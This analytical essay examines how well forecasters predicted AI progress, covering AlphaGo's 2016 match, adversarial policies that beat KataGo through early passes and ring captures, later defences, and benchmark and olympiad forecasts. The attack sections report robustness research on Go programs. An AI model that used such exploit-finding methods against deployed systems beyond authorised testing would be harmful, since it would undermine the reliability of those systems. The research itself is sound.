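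The published gain of almost 600 points is about two and a half dan ranks, using the *Nature* paper's figure of 230 points per dan. In comparison, pookpooi's scenario of steady improvement implied a gain of nearly four ranks, and his scenario of a near-plateau implied two. His guess was therefore fairly good, although another member, Mike Novack, rightly objected that nobody knew whether the February and October versions had run on the same hardware.

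### What the other explanations cover

A 5–0 win gives only a lower limit on the winner's strength. Professional reviewers who took AlphaGo's play against Fan as its full strength may have overlooked this, but that explains less of their error than one would expect. CNRS News reported that DeepMind's engineers agreed with the reviewers that the October version would have lost to Lee, so the reviewers had judged that version about right. Miikkulainen instead took the sweep as a reason not to back Lee. This was weak evidence, because even with a generous starting assumption, the five formal games implied only about a 20% chance for AlphaGo against Lee.

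The analogy with chess explains only two forecasts in the table, those of Schaeffer and Jean-Pierre. It also leads to different predictions depending on which point in chess history one compares AlphaGo to. GeekWire used the same history to suggest that AlphaGo might lose in March and win soon afterwards, as Deep Blue had done within about a year.

Faith in human intuition influenced the forecasts of Lee Sedol and Jean-Pierre, who thought AlphaGo much better at brute-force calculation than at intuitive reasoning. It does not explain why Ke Jie picked Lee. The American Go E-Journal quotes Ke as saying that he could not tell from the game records which player was the machine, and that AlphaGo had a very good sense of balance.

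Some players were probably under pressure to sound confident, but people with no such pressure made the same forecast. *Part 4* claims that nearly all polls on the eve of the match had 75–85% of voters choosing Lee. It doesn't list the polls, but the Life in 19x19 figures are in that range (78%, excluding undecided votes). It adds that a contest among Dutch Go players gave a similar result. The prize gave the 106 entrants, who included some of Europe's strongest amateurs, a reason to enter what they really expected. Mateusz Surma, a Polish 1 dan professional, admitted afterwards in the European Go Federation's *AlphaGo and the future of go* that he had expected Lee to win 5–0. Lee himself said after the first game that he had never thought he would lose, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *In big win for AI, Google computer AlphaGo defeats legendary Go player*.

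Shared evidence explains why so many people agreed and why they were so sure. Every reviewer had the same five game records, and many also relied on one another. Kierulf and Jean-Pierre both used Kim's review, so three rows of the table rest partly on one person's reading of the games. If the errors of any two reviewers have a correlation of *r*, then *n* reviewers are worth

*n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

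independent ones. With a correlation of 0.8, ten reviewers are worth 1.2 independent opinions, and a hundred are worth only 1.25. Someone who heard the tenth professional pick Lee had learned almost nothing that the first had not already told them.

The reviewers judged the October version soundly, but they all misjudged the match because the game records they shared contained no information about how strong AlphaGo would be in March. The forecasters who did better mostly had other information, such as how fast AlphaGo had improved during 2015, or what DeepMind's staff said and when DeepMind chose to play. Hajin Lee's even forecast is an example.

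Luck also played a part, since some people in a group this large will be right for poor reasons. Tumtumtum, another voter on Life in 19x19, chose a 3–2 win for AlphaGo, but the rest of the post argued for a very strange opening that the program would be unable to handle. Lee tried an odd early move in the first game and lost.

### When experts forecast well

Psychologists have studied when experts can be trusted, and Muehlhauser, in his review of AI forecasts, cites a table by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala (2012) that summarises this research. Experts tend to do well when the thing they judge stays the same, when they meet the same kind of problem repeatedly and when they soon find out whether they were right. They do badly on one-off questions about things that change. The professionals' task involved both kinds of judgement.

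Assessing a finished game meets all the favourable conditions, because a professional does it thousands of times, the record doesn't change, and playing the same opponents again shows whether the assessment was sound. None of these conditions held for predicting how strong a program would be after five more months of training, which no Go professional had ever had to do. Programmers such as Kierulf had watched programs improve, but not programs of this kind.

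Simple formulas often predict better than experts. *Clinical Versus Mechanical Prediction* (Grove et al., 2000) compared the two across 136 studies of health and behaviour. The formulas were about 10% more accurate on average, and the experts were clearly better in only 6–16% of the studies. Muehlhauser cites Carie Mullins's 2012 review of technology forecasts, the most thorough he knew of, which suggested that extending quantitative trends was usually more accurate than expert judgement or any other method. The day before the match, Brundage used the same kind of research to argue against trusting experts' gut feelings about Go.

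But a simple formula also produced the worst forecast of the match. The Elo calculation, done correctly, gave AlphaGo a 0.9% chance, lower than the probability given by any person in the table. Kirby's model of steady growth also favoured Lee. The formulas that favoured AlphaGo were pookpooi's line through its ranks and Brundage's flawed hardware projection. A formula has an advantage over an expert only if it includes the deciding factor, which here was AlphaGo's rate of improvement, and there were hardly any data on that.

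Trained generalists are another alternative to experts. The Good Judgment Project, which identified the first superforecasters, took part in forecasting tournaments run by the US intelligence community. AI Impacts' *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* quotes the project's researchers as saying that it beat the official control group by 60% in the first year and 78% in the second, and did 25–30% better than a prediction market of professional analysts with access to classified information. Gavin Leech and Misha Yagudin's *Comparing top forecasters and domain experts* (2022) reviews this research and attributes part of the margin over the analysts' market to the way the project combined its forecasts. It concludes that the evidence that superforecasters beat experts is weaker than people usually claim.

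The project's training taught people to take an "outside view", which means starting from how similar cases turned out. Jean-Pierre did this with the history of chess programs, but it misled him because chess was only one case and its programs had improved differently from Go programs. He would probably have given a higher figure if he had chosen backgammon, where self-play had succeeded early. He also kept his forecast at 5% after another user pointed out what DeepMind's choice of date implied. Muehlhauser had noticed that people's overall estimates of AI timelines also rarely moved when he changed their minds about one part of their reasoning, which made him suspect that their stated reasons had not produced those estimates.

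### Whether Lee was a reasonable favourite

A forecaster in February 2016 knew that the October version of AlphaGo was rated about 375 points below Lee, but not how much the program had gained since. If every gain from 0 to 400 points, in steps of 100, is treated as equally likely, AlphaGo has a 21% chance of winning the match. Extending the range to 600 points raises its chance to 40%. The higher limit benefits from hindsight, since it is close to the gain DeepMind later published, but a careful forecaster could not have ruled it out.

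In the second case, 4–1 to Lee is still the most likely score, at 22%. The actual result, 4–1 to AlphaGo, has a 15% chance. Someone could therefore sensibly predict 4–1 to Lee while giving AlphaGo a 40% chance of winning the match. A predicted score alone doesn't show how overconfident the forecaster was, so a "Lee 4–1" vote in a forum poll may have been a good forecast.

Better-informed people were also unsure. Hassabis, who had seen the test results, publicly put the odds at 50:50, and Hajin Lee said the same. Li Zhe, a Chinese 6 dan, said in January that a program might beat the best humans "maybe in March, maybe within a year", the American Go E-Journal reported. Giving Hassabis's 50% the same weight as the estimates above puts AlphaGo's chance of winning between 35% and 45%. It was therefore reasonable to favour Lee Sedol by a modest margin, and the two crowds at 64–65% were more confident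 than the public evidence required.

Giving AlphaGo a 5% chance was much harder to defend. A forecaster had to be nearly certain that it had gained less than about 200 rating points, and nobody outside DeepMind had evidence for that. By mid-February, Hassabis had also said publicly that players were underestimating the improvement. His company was promoting the match, so it was sensible to discount the remark, but forecasters should still have given it some weight.

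The fourth game is the best evidence for the professionals who doubted AlphaGo. *Part 4* reports that, among other weaknesses, reviewers such as Younggil An had suggested before the match that the program misjudged complicated moves whose consequences appear only later. Kierulf had also written that nobody knew how it would cope with more complex fighting. Lee played move 78 in just such a fight. The reviewers seem to have been right about the kind of position that would trouble the program, but AlphaGo lost only one game this way. To be the favourite, Lee had to be able to reach such positions and find the right move in them in more than half of the games. After the match, he said that AlphaGo was still at a level that humans could challenge (Janjevic, 2016, *AlphaGo wins final match in duel against Lee*).

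## Forecasts of later AI systems made from earlier versions

In May 2017 AlphaGo won all four of its games in Wuzhen, three against Ke Jie and one against a team of five Chinese professionals. In the Life in 19x19 poll that accompanies pookpooi's *Predict AlphaGo on Future of Go Summit in Wuzhen, China* (2017), 46 of 53 voters had expected it to win both events, and three more had expected it to beat Ke but lose to the team. In the 2016 poll, only 23 of 113 votes had gone to AlphaGo.

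The forum member daal joked that "our predictions have gotten better too". Another member, Tryss, answered that voters in 2016 had very little information, and that he had chosen "too close to call" because that year's poll had no option for "too little info available". Tryss's explanation is better, because after AlphaGo's 60 straight online wins in January 2017, even a voter who assumed it had not improved since would have picked it. The 2017 poll therefore cannot show whether Go players had learned to allow for improvement.

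In a preview for the University of Alberta, Müller and his colleagues Ryan Hayward and Paul Lu told readers to expect AlphaGo to be even stronger than in January. They called Ke the likely underdog, though he could search the 60 games for weaknesses and would have hours to think, while the online players had at most a minute per move.

The Metaculus question *Will a human beat AlphaGo in 2017?* (2017) drew 181 forecasters and shows a 1% chance of a human win, but that figure is undated and probably comes from the end of the year. The crowd scored 89.5 over the year, about what a steady forecast of 7% would have scored. A steady 1% would have scored 98.6. DeepMind retired AlphaGo from competition after Wuzhen, so nobody could have beaten it in the last seven months of 2017. If the crowd stayed at 1% for all that time, it must have averaged about 16% before.

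Metaculus' *OK, fine, can FIVE human Go masters defeat AlphaGo?* (2017) opened after Ke Jie lost his first game to AlphaGo. Seventeen people gave the team a 15% chance of winning, and the team lost. The forecasters had no record of professionals playing AlphaGo as a team.

### The weakness in KataGo

By 2022, KataGo was the strongest Go program available to the public. It learns by self-play, much as AlphaGo Zero did. Professionals and amateurs had been playing against it and analysing their games with it since 2019, and its record gave no reason to think that an amateur could beat it without a handicap.

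In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues trained a program, which they call the adversary, purely to beat KataGo. It started from a random network and played against a fixed copy of KataGo, learning only from its own moves so that it would not simply imitate its opponent. Its search used KataGo's own network to predict replies. The researchers could query that network in any position but did not use its weights. They began with an early, weak version of KataGo, moved to later ones as the adversary started winning, and finally let KataGo search more before each move.

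The first adversary won by getting KataGo's network, playing without search, to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules used for computer Go. After the researchers added a rule against such passes, this adversary lost all 1,000 of its test games. They then trained a new adversary against the repaired program, and it found a different attack. It lets KataGo build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. KataGo's network often estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until one move before the capture.

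Search is measured in visits, roughly the number of positions a program examines before a move. The researchers estimate that KataGo is much stronger than any human with 4,096 visits, but the adversary won 97.3% of 1,000 games against it at that setting. With ten million visits, which take over an hour a move on a good home computer, KataGo still lost 72% of 50 games. Training the adversary took about 14% of the computing used to train KataGo.

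By the Elo formula, the adversary's 97.3% win rate against KataGo is a lead of about 620 rating points. Yet the adversary is a poor player. Tony Wang, one of the researchers and a novice at Go, beat it by 36.5 and 65.5 points, according to *Human games*, the project's collection of game records. No set of ratings can describe a circle in which the adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and a novice beats the adversary.

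Kellin Pelrine, a strong amateur on the research team, learned the attack by studying the adversary's games. According to Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot*, he won 14 of 15 games against KataGo without computer help during play. Wang and colleagues report that he won even after giving a KataGo program nine handicap stones. Players have since used the same idea against several other top programs.

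Based on KataGo's record, anyone asked in 2021 whether an amateur could beat it would have put the chance near zero. The record was a reliable guide to games against opponents trying to play good Go, but almost nobody had tried to build the strange positions in which the network fails, and self-play rarely produced them. Reviewers in 2016 had made the opposite mistake, giving too much weight to the AlphaGo weaknesses they knew about.

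### Defences against the last attack

KataGo's developer, David Wu, responded in December 2022 by starting a small share of its self-play games (0.08% at first) from positions in which the attack was under way. The old adversary's win rate fell steadily, and it won none of 50 games against a version released in May 2023, even when that version searched only 32 visits. Wang and colleagues then trained their adversary further against the improved program, and it won 47% of games at 4,096 visits using a slightly different ring.

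In *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024) tested three defences more thoroughly. The first was Wu's continuing training on hand-made positions. The second was nine rounds in which an adversary searched for new attacks and KataGo then trained against them. The third was a different type of network. KataGo uses a convolutional network, which combines information from small neighbourhoods of the board, and Wu suspected that such networks evaluate large groups badly. The researchers trained a new program that instead used a transformer, which can relate distant points directly.

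In each case they trained a new attacker against the finished program. The table includes the earlier test by Wang and colleagues and one figure from *Beyond the Board*, an online summary of the later work.

| Defended program | Visits per move | Games won by the new attacker |
|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 4,096 | 47% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 65,536 | 27% |
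| KataGo, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | 65,536 | 42% |
| Transformer program | 65,536 | 78% |

All the defences worked against attacks KataGo had already faced. After nine rounds, it beat its earlier attackers in more than 95% of games when it searched enough. But the last attacker, trained with 26% of the computing used for KataGo's defence, still won 42% of its games. Another, trained with less than 5%, won 81% of games at 512 visits but only 4% at 4,096. Tseng and colleagues also found an attack that does not use a ring, in which KataGo gives away two stones for nothing and a rule against repeating positions stops it from recapturing.

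The defences did make attacks harder, and Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. In a newer paper, *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games*, Ju, Wu and colleagues mixed transformer and convolutional layers and cut the estimated chance of a successful attack from 70% to 24%, measured on 24 games that Wang and colleagues had already published. Defences have usually done well on old attacks, so this result is weak evidence of how the new network would fare against an attacker trained to beat it.

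### Shin Jin-seo and the two stones

Ten years after the Seoul match, forecasters underestimated the human player. In July 2026 Shin Jin-seo, the world's top-ranked player, played three games against KataGo with a two-stone handicap. He put his chance of winning at about 10%, according to Chosun Online's *AIに勝った「人間の囲碁」* (2026). The Korea Times' *Humans strike back* (2026) reports that many experts would have considered one win a success, and that some analysts thought he might need as many as six stones. Shin lost the first game and won the other two, by 4.5 and 11.5 points. If his 10% estimate was for each game, it implied less than a 3% chance of winning at least two.

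The pessimists could reason from an estimate, given by Chosun Online, that the AlphaGo of ten years earlier would need three stones to play KataGo on level terms. Since that AlphaGo had beaten Lee 4–1, a top professional should need more than three. This reasoning accounts for the programs' improvement but assumes that the players had not improved since 2016. Park Jung-sang, a 9 dan who commented on the match, said that without ten years of training with AI, people would have struggled even with three stones.

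The conditions may have helped Shin as well. KataGo reportedly had 20 seconds a move. Shin thought its weakness was that it is "too perfect", since it takes no desperate risks when it is behind, as it is at the start of a handicap game. He doesn't seem to have needed the ring attack. Korea JoongAng Daily's *‘Shin-telligence’ beats an actual AI in two-stone handicap Go match* reports that in the second game he played an opening sequence of more than 50 moves without error, then won a fight in the centre. Three games are little evidence, and Shin said he couldn't be confident of beating KataGo consistently with two stones.

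### Forecasts outside Go

Professional forecasters similarly underestimated AI progress in mathematics. In August 2021 the machine-learning researcher Jacob Steinhardt paid forecasters to predict scores on several benchmarks, including MATH, a set of school competition problems on which the best system then scored about 7%. They expected about 13% by the end of June 2022 and 52% by mid-2025. Google's Minerva model scored 50% in June 2022, close to the level they had expected three years later.

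Christiano and Yudkowsky, who had argued about AlphaGo, also estimated the probability that an AI system would win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad, the main contest for school pupils, by 2025. Christiano looked up past problems and medal thresholds and said 8%. Yudkowsky said at least 16%. In July 2025, systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI both reached the gold standard by solving five of the six problems. Yudkowsky's forecast was closer, but he too had thought the result unlikely, and the gap between the two forecasts of a single event is far too small to show whose view of AI progress is right.

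The Forecasting Research Institute had asked the same question in a 2022 tournament. Superforecasters put the chance of a gold medal by 2025 at 2.3%, and AI experts put it at 8.6%. The superforecasters typically expected it in 2035 and the experts in 2030, ten and five years later than it happened. Because the tournament ran from June to October, most participants could have known how badly the MATH forecast had just failed.

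Steinhardt's forecasters were too optimistic about another benchmark, which measures how often a program recognises images altered to fool it. They expected the best accuracy to rise from about 66% to 70% within the year, but it reached only about 67%. As in Go, progress on ordinary performance was a poor predictor of progress against an opponent looking for mistakes.

Famous misses are a biased sample, because people remember the results that surprised them. The full set of AI questions that Metaculus had resolved by 2021 is a fairer sample. Of 41 questions asking whether some development would happen by a date, the crowd's forecasts implied that 17 or 18 would come true, and 11 did. A result that low would occur by chance about 2.5% of the time if the questions were independent. But one burst of progress could settle several questions, so the evidence that the crowd expected too much progress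 is weaker than it would be if they were independent.

Another 16 questions had numerical answers, such as a benchmark score. Progress was faster than the crowd expected on half of them and slower on the other half. But the crowd's ranges were much too narrow. It gave each range an even chance of containing the answer, so about eight should have, but only two did. Some misses had mundane causes. On one question nobody seems to have tried to beat the existing score, and on another the forecast was wrong because bitcoin mining drove up the price of graphics chips.

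### How evaluators use a test of one version

People who test AI models for dangerous abilities now treat a model's failure at a task as weak evidence that it can't do the task. METR, a non-profit that runs such tests, has published guidelines to keep evaluators from underestimating a model. It advises them to separate real limits from failures that a little more work could fix, such as a refusal or a badly formatted answer, and to leave a safety margin for later improvements.

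Such improvements can be large even if nobody retrains the model from scratch. Tom Davidson and colleagues estimated in 2023 that most of the techniques they surveyed, including better prompts and access to tools, raised benchmark scores by as much as a fivefold increase in training computation would. For example, the KataGo network that Wang and colleagues attacked plays at about the level of a top-100 European player without search, but far better than the best humans with 4,096 search visits a move.

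Wang and colleagues apply the same logic to weaknesses. A successful attack shows that a program is at least that easy to exploit, and a better attack may show that it is even easier. A failed attack shows only that the program resisted that particular attack, as the May 2023 version of KataGo illustrates.

Choosing how large a margin to allow for improvement is difficult. For the October version of AlphaGo, the margin would have had to cover a gain of almost 600 rating points in five months.
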